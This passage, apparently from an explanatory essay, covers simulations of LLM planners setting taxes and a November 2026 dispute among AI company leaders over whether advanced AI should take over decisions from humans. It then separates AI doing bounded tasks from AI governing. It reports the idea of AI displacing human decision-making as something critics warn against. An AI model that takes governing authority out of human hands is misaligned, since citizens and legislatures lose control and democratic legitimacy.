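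These simulations are very weak evidence about real elections. Karten and colleagues describe only one run of each size, and the voters had no parties, newspapers, courts or constitution. In a society of three, each worker might have an income bracket to themselves, so a vote on tax rates is nearly a vote on one person's bill. Real electorates are too large for that, and equal-treatment rules limit what a majority can do to a small group. Still, the runs illustrate that electing a planner doesn't by itself protect a minority or keep taxes stable.

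### Governing, or completing a task?

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. The argument began on 25 November with an Axios article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which described a debate over whether humans should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". It reported that some people at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions from humans. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

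Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), in Newsweek, quotes him as saying that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for an international agreement, under a title that included the words "humans must remain in control of AI".

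These statements don't settle how much of a tax an AI may design, because none of them was about tax and everyone quoted opposes handing government to AI. Amodei's distinction is the most useful here. He opposes letting AI govern, but Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as open to more AI agency in tasks like "driving a car, designing a cancer drug, or writing software end-to-end".

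Tax design includes both tasks, such as calculating what a schedule would raise, and governing, such as deciding how much a rich person's loss should count. The second is governing even when the decision is written as a number in a program. An AI that moves rates each year within limits set by law is somewhere between the two, and where it falls depends largely on how wide the limits are. If it may move the top rate by 1 percentage point to meet a revenue target, the tax bill of someone with $800,000 above the threshold changes by at most $8,000, and the legislature has made nearly all the choices. If it may move the rate by 20 points, as the planner in the LLM Economist can, the same person's bill can change by $160,000 in a year without a vote.
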